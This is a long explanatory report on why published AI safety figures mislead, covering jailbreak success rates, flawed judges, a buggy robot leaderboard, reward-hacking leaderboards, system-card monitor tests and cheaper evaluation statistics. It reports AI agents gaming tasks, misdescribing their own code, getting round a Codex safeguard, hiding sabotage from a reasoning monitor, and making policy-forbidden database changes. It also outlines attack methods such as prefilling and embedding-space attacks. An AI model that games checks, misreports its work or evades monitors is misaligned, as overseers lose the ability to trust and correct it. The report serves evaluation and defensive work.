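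Published attack success rates can differ widely even for the same events. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports both "100% attack success rates" and one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%, for public attack competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. For a month-long contest with UK AISI, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. The contest covered 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours, an average of about 1,860 attempts for each pairing of a model with a behaviour. An attack with a 0.25% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in that many tries 99% of the time. The 100% figure therefore describes what a large crowd of motivated attackers can achieve, while the 4% figure describes the risk in a single conversation.

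### Harmless requests and uneven judges

Even rates with the same counting rule can fail the second condition, validity. Chu and colleagues meant their 160 requests to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but some are ordinary questions, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps. In some categories, 80% to 94% of the requests "succeeded" with one try and no jailbreak. Chu and colleagues also highlighted that attacks on political topics succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and found that answering one would clearly violate the policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. Models get a worse safety score here for answering harmless questions, so this error makes them look more dangerous than they are.

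An imperfect judge can also make two equally safe models look different. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of each model's outputs. Most of its errors are missed harmful answers for one model and false alarms for the other, so the published rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. The judge's overall accuracy for each model, which few papers report, is the same here, so readers would need its recall and false positive rate for each model to see the problem.

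Some recent attack studies check apparent successes more carefully. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. The same five judge models re-examined every apparent success, and the study counted only those that at least four judges confirmed. This removes many false alarms, but it can't recover harmful answers that the first check missed, and it discards some real successes. If each judge catches 80% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, about a quarter of the real successes they re-examine will get fewer than four votes. The resulting success rate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, whereas attack papers are usually criticized for reporting rates that are too high.

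### A robot leaderboard that added risk for success

Scoring software can produce wrong figures even when no judgement is involved. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (Jiang, 2026) audits VLA-Arena, a benchmark and public leaderboard for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. VLA-Arena reports how often each model succeeds and a "cost" for unsafe events, such as touching an obstacle or knocking something over. A lower cost is supposed to mean a safer robot.

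Jiang first tested the software with a robot that never moves. The robot can't knock anything over, so any fall the software records must be an error. The released version recorded teapots falling in 86.7% of trials, and stationary objects in another group of tasks falling in all 1,950 trials. The current version recorded no falls in 5,720 trials on the same scenes.

The software detects a fall by comparing an object's position with a stored reference, and the reference was wrong. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the simulator stored a random starting pose for each object as the reference, then moved the object to its official starting pose without updating it. A teapot therefore seemed to have turned, typically by 38 to 102 degrees. The code also mixed up the order of the four numbers that describe a rotation, which made the check more sensitive. In the tasks with stationary obstacles,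 the reference was about 7 cm too high, and the software counted any drop of more than 5 cm as a fall.

These false falls made more successful models look more dangerous, because the software checked for falls only when the robot completed its task. If it had always counted them, they would have raised every model's cost about equally. In the easiest moving-obstacle tasks, each success added an average of 6.85 false cost units. A model that succeeded 80% of the time would therefore gain about 5.5 false units per attempt, and one that succeeded 20% of the time about 1.4.

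To find out whether this changed a ranking, Jiang scored identical recordings of two models, π0 and SmolVLA, with both versions of the software:

| Software version | Cost of π0 (500 runs) | Cost of SmolVLA (600 runs) | Apparently safer |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Released | 6.4 | 3.9 | SmolVLA |
| Current | 1.1 | 15.3 | π0 |

Each robot's behavior was the same in both rows. Without the fall penalty, the models had almost equal costs under the released version. Most of the gap under the current version comes from how it counts contact with the gripper, and Jiang doesn't treat either order as a true safety ranking. The audit shows that the published order reflected π0's higher success rate, but it doesn't establish which robot is safer.

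The leaderboard doesn't state which version produced each entry, so Jiang checked the numbers for signs of which one was used. In one group of tasks, a quirk of the released version makes the cost exactly ten times the success rate. Of 30 leaderboard entries, 26 are compatible with the released version. This doesn't prove that the faulty code produced them, but it is hard to see why the current version would so often give such numbers. The maintainers had described the rewrite as a "non-breaking" bug fix, and the version that people install by default still contains the error.

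### Four evaluators on 2,160 episodes

The robot audit compared two versions of one scoring program. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, compared four methods that companies and researchers use as if they were interchangeable. Agents handled 2,160 simulated customer requests to an airline and a shop, in which they could change records in a database. The four methods were:

- the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one;
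- a language-model judge that reads the conversation;
- the same judge with the company's policy document;
- a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database in a task that called for no change, or left it alone in a task that called for one.

When the language-model judge scored the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. If both methods passed half of the episodes at random, they would agree on 50%. The judge was therefore very consistent but nearly useless as a substitute for the benchmark's scoring.

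Two people also labelled 120 episodes, and in 11 of them the agent had made a database change that the policy forbade. Im calls this a premature commitment. In a typical case, a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow, the agent cancels the booking anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. The judge passed 10 or 11 of these 11 episodes, depending on whether it had the policy or the full transcript. A judge using a stronger model still passed 6. With the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

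The simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, but a premature commitment is almost exactly what it looks for. Using the rule also requires knowing in advance whether a task calls for a change, which a company with real customers usually doesn't know, and the rule would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking. With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger judge's 6 out of 11 runs from about 23% to 83%. Still, a company that relied on the weaker judge would have reported almost no forbidden changes, while the rule found them in 11.1% of all episodes without extra safeguards.

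The benchmark's own scoring is also imperfect. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that on the same airline tasks, 8% to 17% of the database changes violated the policy even though the final database was correct.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

In early December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent takes a shortcut that satisfies a task's scoring without doing the task properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan runs each variant five times, and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

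| Comparison | Gap in points | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 62.0 | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Grok 4.7 (50.9%) | 46.8 | no |
| Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) | 11.9 | possibly |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (14.1%) | 10.0 | possibly |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) | 3.3 | possibly |
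| GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) | 0.3 | easily |

The last column rests on a rough calculation. The noisiest case is a model that always cheats in some scenarios and never in the others, because its score then depends entirely on which 25 scenarios the evaluators happened to write. The standard error of a score $m$ is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{25}},$$

or about 10 points for a score near 50%. A gap of 62 points is far too large to be an accident of sampling even then. A gap of 12 points between two such models is smaller than its own standard error of about 14. Real models are probably steadier than this, and since all of them faced the same scenarios, a comparison scenario by scenario could settle some of the "possibly" rows. Anyone can try this, because Gray Swan publishes results for each model and environment.

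Scores depend on how runs are spread across scenarios as well as on the number of runs, and at the top of the table a single scenario can decide the order. A model averages 0.8% over 25 scenarios if it cheats in one run out of five in one scenario and never in the others. It scores about 4.1% if it always cheats in one scenario and almost never elsewhere. The tracker must include more than five runs for some scenarios, since 125 equally weighted runs can't produce a score of 1.1%.

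An interval computed from the runs also leaves out the judge's errors. The judge probably wrongly flags less than about 1% of honest runs, at least for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest score. If it wrongly flagged 3%, that model would have scored around 3% even without cheating. The judge's errors could explain the whole 62-point gap only if it missed nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating and caught most of Gemini's. The low scores are less certain than the gap. If the judge caught only half of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating, the true rate would be 1.6%, which is still low but twice the published figure.

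Cheating can be hard to recognise. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a different cheating benchmark and at first took several of the grader's flags for false alarms. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misdescribed its own code and the grader was right. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on this benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two are tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Both benchmarks may be accurate for their own scenarios. Like any propensity, a cheating rate depends on the situation, so readers interested in other situations should expect the models' order to change.

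Adding a sentence to the prompt can also change a model's cheating rate. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate in one environment fell from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls these quick experiments tentative, but the effect on Fable 5.2 is as large as many of the gaps on the leaderboard.

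What counts as cheating can also be unclear. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program after being told that the test measured its "ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five. An evaluator who counts engine use as cheating would therefore report 100% or 0%, depending on whether the term is defined. The model isn't entirely excused, since it never disclosed the engine in its final output, but a figure of "100% cheating" would mostly measure how it interpreted an ambiguous word. Some of Gray Swan's categories need similar judgement, such as crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one of its examples, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a file that another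 team was using.

Press reports can obscure how many attempts a score covers, even when the tracker makes this clear. Gray Swan labels its scores for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt. For another test, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads, Faisal writes that attacks on an Nvidia model succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%, so the figure almost certainly means that 94.3% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. If all the attacks were equally hard, that would be about 17% per attempt. Comparing the 94.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% for chemical misuse would be misleading because the two figures cover different harms and different numbers of attempts.

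### Samples, judges and human checks in two system cards

Developers' own figures reach more readers than any of these audits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison used difficult requests from real use and from human testers who tried to provoke failures. Such a comparison is fair only if nobody chose the requests because the older model had failed on them. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 10% of requests, but not on the same ones. On a test made up of the older model's failures, the older model would fail 100% of the time and the newer one perhaps 10%.

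The GPT-6 Astra system card includes one unusually large sample. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a summary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, reports a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex, in which Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol. Tasks from real work avoid many of the problems of invented scenarios, and 54,000 of them can reveal failures that 300 prompts would miss. But a flag isn't a confirmed failure. If many of the flags are false alarms that both models trigger equally, OpenAI's figure understates the real improvement.

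Futurum Group also reports that Astra never tried to get around a Codex safeguard called Auto-Review, while Sol did so in 5% of cases. This result probably comes from a different test than the simulation, which had a sample of 54,000, because the contents list of OpenAI's card puts Auto-Review in a separate section, far from the simulation. If the Auto-Review test had only 100 trials, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with about 0.006% if it had 54,000.

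The card has a long chapter on how well monitors can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, including when the model tries to evade them. It also includes outside evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and how one test that planted a temptation to cheat related to that training. This matters because a model can do well in a situation that appeared in its training without behaving well elsewhere.

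In its summary of Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the agency Digital Applied (2026) quotes success rates for attacks that hide instructions in material the coding agent reads. The rate is 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. To interpret these rates, a reader needs to know both the number of attempts and whether the percentage counts attempts or scenarios. The improvement is fivefold either way, but the level of risk differs greatly. If the percentage counts attempts, and all scenarios are equally hard, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed about 56% of the time against Fable 5 and 98.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. If it counts scenarios broken within 200 attempts, Fable 5 is extremely resistant.

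The card also reports a test of hidden sabotage. According to Digital Applied, a monitor that read the model's reasoning missed none of the sabotage, but 9.2% went undetected when the model stopped writing its reasoning out. A reader who saw only the first result would think much better of the safeguard.

Two days after publication, Anthropic corrected several errors in the card, including figures labeled with the wrong model name and a score attributed to the wrong effort setting. Small mistakes like these are likely in any document of that length, and they are visible only because the company keeps a public list of changes.

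Some of the most important statements in system cards are judgments expressed in words rather than rates. In the card for the next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader who followed only the percentages could have missed the change.

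UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is a better model for disclosure about a judge than either company's headlines, because in a few sentences it gives readers the likely direction of the error and the reason for it. The report explains that the institute used a language model to search agents' records for cheating, revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It then tells readers to treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.

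### Which way each shortcut moves the figure

Only some of the errors make AI look safer. In the table, "up" means the published figure is usually too high. The last column lists whose work or product looks better because of the error, but that isn't evidence that they caused it.

| Shortcut | Usual direction | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the best of many tries as if it were one | attack success up | designers of the attack |
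| One try per request, or randomness switched off | attack success down | the model's developer |
| Harmless requests in a "harmful" test set | attack success up | designers of the attack |
| A judge with false alarms, on a fairly safe model | failure rate up | designers of the attack, rival developers |
| A judge that misses harm | failure rate down | the model's developer |
| Re-checking only the apparent successes | failure rate down | the model's developer |
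| A judge from the model's own provider | failure rate down | the model's developer |
| Too few trials for a rare failure | usually down to 0%, occasionally far up | usually the model's developer |
| A low cap on an agent's tokens | dangerous capability down | a developer that wants to avoid extra safeguards |
| Not checking agents for cheating in capability tests | capability up | a developer that advertises capability |
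| A test that the model recognises | misbehaviour usually down | the model's developer |
| Scoring software that nobody has tested | either way | hard to predict |

The US government's own testing supports the row on cheating in capability tests. CAISI, the centre at NIST that evaluates AI models, searched the logs of its agent evaluations and found agents that had obtained the solutions or exploited the grader. Their scores overstated what they could do. In a test of dangerous capabilities, the same error would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

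Several shortcuts often affect the same figure, and their effects can partly cancel out. A jailbreak paper might switch off the model's randomness, which lowers the attack success rate, and use a judge with many false alarms, which raises it. Readers can't tell from the list of shortcuts alone whether the final figure is too high or too low. Readers who assume that developers' figures are too low and attackers' figures too high will often be right, but they would have been wrong about the robot leaderboard and possibly about OpenAI's flags.

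It is much easier to show that a figure is distorted than that anyone meant to distort it. The audits by Jiang and by Chouldechova and colleagues measured how far particular choices moved particular figures, but neither shows that anyone made those choices to get a better result. Huang and colleagues described their method in enough detail for others to spot the mismatch. The people who run VLA-Arena gained nothing obvious from making successful robots look dangerous. Gray Swan has a clearer conflict of interest because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. However, Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is also working with Nvidia on new benchmarks, but it published the 94.3% figure for Nvidia's model.

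Errors can favour the publisher without any intent to deceive. A team will probably look for a bug if its new attack scores 10%, but may not if it scores 90%. Anthropic's misleading zero on the bias test also looked like good news at first. Someone could find out how common this is by collecting published safety figures that later needed correction and counting how many of the errors had favoured the publisher.

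## How far can the tradeoff be loosened?

Evaluators found a much cheaper way to reproduce HELM's ranking of models, but safety evaluations often have to measure a failure rate as well. To get a better figure from the same budget, evaluators can correct a cheap judge with a few human labels, stop a test once it is precise enough, build a cheaper judge, or use a cheap attack to predict the results of expensive ones. These methods all work much better for common failures than for rare ones.

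### Correcting a judge with 500 human labels

People can't read every output in a large test, but they can read a random sample and use it to measure how far off the automated judge is. The method, called prediction-powered inference, has four steps:

1. The judge rules on every output.
2. Trained people label a random sample of the outputs.
3. The evaluator compares the judge's rate of "harmful" verdicts on that sample with the people's rate. The difference is an estimate of the judge's error.
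4. The evaluator subtracts this error from the judge's rate on the remaining outputs.

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and people label 500 of them. They find 52 harmful, or 10.4%. The judge catches 49 of these but also flags 24 harmless outputs, so it flags 14.6% of the 500, which is 4.2 points too high. It flags 14.0% of the other 9,500 outputs. Subtracting the 4.2 points gives a corrected rate of 9.8%.

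The subtraction removes the judge's bias on average, but it adds noise because 500 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error. With a poor judge, the corrected rate can be less certain than the rate from people's labels alone. Evaluators can avoid this by taking a weighted average of the two rates. In this example, the best weight on the corrected rate is 63%.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
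|---|---:|---:|
| Judge alone, 10,000 outputs | 14.0% | 13.3%–14.7% |
| People alone, 500 outputs | 10.4% | 7.7%–13.1% |
| Judge, corrected | 9.8% | 7.7%–11.9% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 8.2%–11.8% |

If the true rate is 10%, the judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is the only interval that doesn't contain that rate. The weighted average is about as precise as 1,100 human labels alone. The evaluator gains accuracy for little money, but has to wait for people to label the sample.

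### The limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that this saving has a ceiling. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a single true verdict. With $n$ human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts, the lowest possible variance of the estimate is

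$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2),$$

so $n$ labels do the work of at most $n/(1-\rho^2)$. The judge's verdicts account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in the true verdicts, and more of them can remove only that share of the uncertainty. Reducing the rest takes more human labels.

By the main theorem, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it judges. With such a judge, 500 labels give an estimate no more precise than 1,000 labels would give without one. The model is right when it gives the correct answer to an exam question or a safe answer in a safety test.

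To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time. A judge that is no more accurate than the model makes mistakes on at least 10% of outputs. At best, it catches all the harmful outputs and raises an equal number of false alarms. Half of its flags are then wrong, and $\rho^2$ is only 0.44.

The proof assumes that people label a random sample correctly, and that both they and the judge give yes-or-no verdicts. It also assumes that the method is right on average and doesn't model which kinds of prompt the judge gets wrong. When Dorner and colleagues let the judge give a probability instead of a verdict, the savings improved, but a similar limit of two still applied to prediction-powered inference. They also show that if the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. A judge that makes half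 as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four.

In experiments on a general-knowledge test and a set of chatbot comparisons, the largest possible saving with yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest judges of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, gains rarely exceeded 50%. None of this work used harm labels, but the proof also applies to safety tests.

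High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee any saving either. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and a judge flags 1% of outputs at random. The judge agrees with people on 98% of outputs and reports the right rate, but its verdicts contain no information about which outputs are harmful, so they don't help an evaluator who doesn't already know that the judge is unbiased.

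### Is harm easier to recognise than to produce?

Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit of two doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than the task itself. Safety evaluation may not meet this condition, even though recognising instructions for a bomb is easier than writing ones that work. The theorem compares the judge's accuracy with the share of outputs that are safe, and a model can be safe just by refusing. Because refusing is easy, a well-trained model can give safe outputs more than 99% of the time.

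The strict judge from the earlier examples, with a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, is right on 95% of outputs whatever the failure rate. Its value still depends heavily on how often the model fails:

| True failure rate | $\rho^2$ | 500 labels do the work of at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.81 | 2,630 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 1,270 |
| 1% | 0.14 | 580 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 510 |

When failures are rare, $\rho^2$ is roughly recall times precision, and precision is very low because most of the judge's flags are false alarms. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the judge is almost useless for this purpose. At that rate, a random sample of 500 outputs also has a 61% chance of containing no harmful output, in which case people can't use it to tell how many the judge misses.

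Judges can easily avoid the limit when attacks often succeed. The web-search agents described earlier failed about 46% of the time, and their judge was right on about 97% of outputs. With a judge like that, 500 labels could replace about 4,300.

A judge can also exceed the limit on a safe model if it almost never flags a plain refusal. Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 outputs are refusals that the judge gets right, and half of the other 200 are harmful. If the judge catches 80 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones, it makes 40 mistakes, fewer than the 100 harmful outputs. The 500 labels could then give an estimate as precise as about 1,400 labels would without the judge. Evaluators should therefore check how a judge handles refusals before they rely on it. OpenAI's moderation tool would do badly, since it flagged dozens of refusals in the study by Wan and colleagues.

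Evaluators can also narrow the uncertainty by having people label every output the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the model fails 1% of the time and the strict judge flags 590 of 10,000 outputs, 95 of them harmful. With 1,000 labels, people could read all 590 and a random 410 of the others. They would find the 95, but probably none of the five harmful outputs that the judge missed. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is about harm the judge doesn't catch. By the rule of three, up to about 0.7% of the unflagged outputs could still be harmful, so the failure rate is between 0.95% and about 1.6%. Labelling 1,000 random outputs and finding ten harmful would give a wider interval, from 0.5% to 1.8%.

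A correction for one model may be wrong for another, because a judge's error changes with the true failure rate and the style of the outputs. An evaluator therefore needs new labels for each new model, attack or style of output. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that builds the judge's recall and false positive rate into the estimate. This method can use different rates for different kinds of output, but the evaluator must know how the judge performs on each kind.

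No correction can make the result more valid than the labels. If the labellers can't tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, the corrected figure will be a precise estimate of what they believe.

### Stopping a test once it is precise enough

Evaluators usually fix the number of runs in advance, for example 200 questions with ten runs each. Some questions don't need ten runs because they give the same result every time. Stopping early saves money, but a careless stopping rule biases the result. Suppose an evaluator tests a model until it first fails, then reports one failure divided by the number of runs. If the model really fails 1% of the time, the average reported rate is 4.7%, because early failures produce very high rates, such as 50% when the model fails on the second run. An evaluator who stops after 50 runs without a failure makes the opposite error, and would report 0% for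 the same model about 61% of the time.

An evaluator who waits for a narrow confidence interval can still stop testing too early if they use the simplest textbook formula. That formula calculates the interval's width from the observed failure rate, so the width is zero after ten runs without a failure. If the model fails in 1% of runs, the test would stop there about 90% of the time.

UK AISI's free tool optstop uses a more careful rule, which Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes in detail. The tool works with credible intervals, ranges that contain the true value with a stated probability given the data and some starting assumptions. It works as follows:

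1. The evaluator puts the questions in random order, so that the early ones aren't all easy, and chooses a target width. In the published tests, this was 5 percentage points for a 97% interval.
2. As results come in, optstop recalculates an interval for each question and for the whole group of questions.
3. It stops repeating a question once that question's interval is narrow enough, and ends the test once the group's interval is.
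4. If the group's interval is still too wide but has stopped shrinking, the tool also ends the test.
5. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the width by five before comparing it with the target, which delays stopping.

For pass-or-fail results, the group estimate comes from the model

$$s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i), \qquad \log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} = \mu + \sigma z_i,$$

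where question $i$ has $s_i$ successes in $n_i$ runs, $\theta_i$ is its chance of success, and $z_i$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The data determine the typical difficulty $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$. This lets the tool combine questions with different numbers of runs, and it uses the other questions to steady its estimate for a question with only a few.

A Bayesian estimate depends on the data and the starting assumptions but not on why testing stopped, and Pilditch gives this as a main justification for the method. This property doesn't guarantee that the intervals contain the true value as often as stated. In simulations with moderate differences between questions, 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

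Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, which combined three kinds of score with low, middling and high performance. Each evaluation completed about 2,000 runs while the tool recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, or 81% on average. The scores at those points were within 2.2 points of the full results, with an average difference of 0.6 points. Savings were smallest for pass-or-fail scores, the most common kind in safety tests, at 59% to 84%. Among these, the test with a score near 5% would have stopped after 318 runs and the one near 50% after 815.

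Part of the saving comes from the original tests being larger than necessary. For the pass-or-fail and continuous scores, Pilditch also took ordinary random samples of the same sizes as the shortened tests, and on average their scores were within 1.7 points of the full result. An evaluator who had known the right size in advance could have planned a shorter test. Optstop's advantage is that it finds the right size while the test is running.

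The interval also covers only the questions in the test. With 198 questions and a score of 50%, uncertainty about other questions of the same kind could be up to 7 points either way, so some of the saved runs may be better used on new questions.

None of the nine settings was a safety test, and none had a score below about 5%. Rare failures are a harder case because the target is an interval width in percentage points. By the usual approximation, a 97% interval that is 5 points wide takes about 1,900 independent runs if the failure rate is 50%, but only about 75 if it is 1%. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test of 75 runs has a 47% chance of recording no failures. A rule that assigns runs where the interval is widest therefore concentrates on categories in which a model fails half the time, although a developer can see after 20 runs that such a model isn't ready for release.

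The safeguard in step 5 is meant to deal with this. In a simulation with a success rate of 0.65%, the tool without the safeguard stopped after 120 runs and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With the safeguard, it stopped after 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. However, Pilditch set the safeguard to apply to estimates below 10% in this simulation. With the default threshold of 1%, an early estimate of 2.7% might not have triggered it.

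The safeguard also applies only to low scores, because it is meant to detect capabilities that a model rarely shows. If a safety test counts each safe answer as a success, a model that is safe 99.5% of the time has a high score and gets no extra runs. Evaluators should count each harmful answer as a success instead. Even then, showing that a model gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 runs without one, whatever the stopping rule.

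The tool mainly saves money and computing time, and saves the most when many short runs are planned. AISI's *Optimal stopping* acknowledges that smaller tests leave less to cut, though avoiding even a few long agent runs can be worthwhile. The paper suggests trying the tool first on finished evaluations, then alongside full evaluations, before letting it stop a test. This is sensible advice for evaluators with old safety data, who could check whether the tool would have stopped the test before the first serious failure.

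### One prompt or a debate

A more accurate judge reduces the number of human labels needed, and the judge doesn't have to be elaborate. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of instructing a language model to grade open-ended answers. One of their four datasets was the 596 HarmBench responses that Gao also used. They added up three people's verdicts to give each response a score from 0 to 3, then measured the average difference between the judge's score and the human score as a share of the scale.

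| Method | Average error across five models |
|---|---:|
| One prompt with the instructions and scoring scale | 10%–15% |
| Software that searches for a better prompt | 12%–47% |
| A scoring scale split into weighted criteria | 20%–39% |
| A scoring scale rewritten in more detail by a model | 44%–52% |
| Prometheus, an older model trained for grading (one prompt) | 35% |

The simplest method performed best with all five models. The failure of the rewritten scale may be only weak evidence against detailed instructions. Four of the five models had errors of almost exactly 43.7%. People found about 45% of these responses harmful, so a judge that gave every response a score of 0 would have an error of about that size. The new instructions probably led the models to give nearly every response the same score.

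The poor result for split criteria is compatible with the good record of checklists written for each test case, because Dev and colleagues had a model divide one general scale into parts. For biology answers, experts had listed the points each answer should contain. Checking one point at a time helped the smaller models but made the two largest slightly less accurate.

Dev and colleagues estimate that their best judge needed less than a thousandth as much time and money as people without expertise. It was more accurate than those people on school essays and about as accurate on biology answers. The comparison involved three people for each subject and didn't include harm labels, so it doesn't show that the judge can replace experts in a safety test. In an earlier RAND study of graders for dangerous biological knowledge, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological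 Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded that their own grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, tried a more elaborate design. A small model first screens out obvious refusals and picks five aspects of safety relevant to the case. One copy of the model then argues that the response is harmful, another defends it, and after up to three rounds a third gives a score out of ten. They tested it on HAJailBench, their collection of 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 models under 12 conditions, from plain requests to conversations where the attacker builds up to the request over several turns.

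The table gives each judge's agreement with people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The last column uses the limit from Dorner and colleagues to estimate how much 500 human labels could be worth with each judge. This estimate treats the agreement score as the correlation, which is roughly right when a judge flags about as many outputs as people do.

| Judge | Agreement | Cost per 10,000 responses | 500 labels could do the work of about |
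|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 0.76 | $9.03 | 1,180 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds of debate | 0.73 | $4.13 | 1,080 |
| Qwen3-14B, one round | 0.70 | $2.87 | 970 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 | $1.24 | 740 |
| Qwen3-4B, three rounds | 0.64 | $2.67 | 850 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | −0.01 | $0.12 | 500 |

Most of the gain comes from the first round of debate. Fourth and fifth rounds cost more and slightly reduced agreement.

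The debate costs less than half as much as GPT-4o, but that saves only about $5 on 10,000 responses. If people charge even $1 for each label, 500 labels cost $500. An evaluator running a single test should therefore buy the most accurate judge available and not worry about its price. Cheap judges matter more to a company that screens live traffic, where the same difference would come to about $49,000 on 100 million responses. (The prices are from summer 2025, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current judge may be both cheaper and better.)

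The comparison may favour GPT-4o. One person scored each response first, and two more reviewed it only if that score and the scores from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek judge were more than two points apart. The reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but they never reviewed human mistakes that matched both models.

Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance here, despite its high agreement with people in another study. The debate's five chosen aspects could also miss an unfamiliar kind of harm. On a second dataset, the debate's agreement was 0.68, still higher than the 0.60 of an earlier multi-agent judge. Attacks on HAJailBench succeeded 5% to 59% of the time, depending on the method, so these results provide little evidence about judging a model that fails once in 1,000 requests.

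Judges trained on labelled examples may also become less accurate as models change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such judges handle future models and new questions, which the usual tests of judges don't cover. An evaluator can check a cheap judge's accuracy by labelling a small random sample of outputs from every new model, which the correction method already requires.

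### A one-second substitute for a 29-minute attack

Sometimes the attack costs far more than the judging. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, asked whether a cheap test could predict how well a model resists expensive attacks. They ran six automated attacks on 33 small open models, using 300 harmful requests. The attacks produced 727 versions of each request, or more than 7 million attempts in total, and a request counted as broken if any version worked. They then compared the results with three cheap tests:

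- direct prompting, which sends the request once, unchanged;
- prefilling, which writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue;
- an embedding-space attack, which changes the numbers that represent the request inside the model, and so requires access to its weights.

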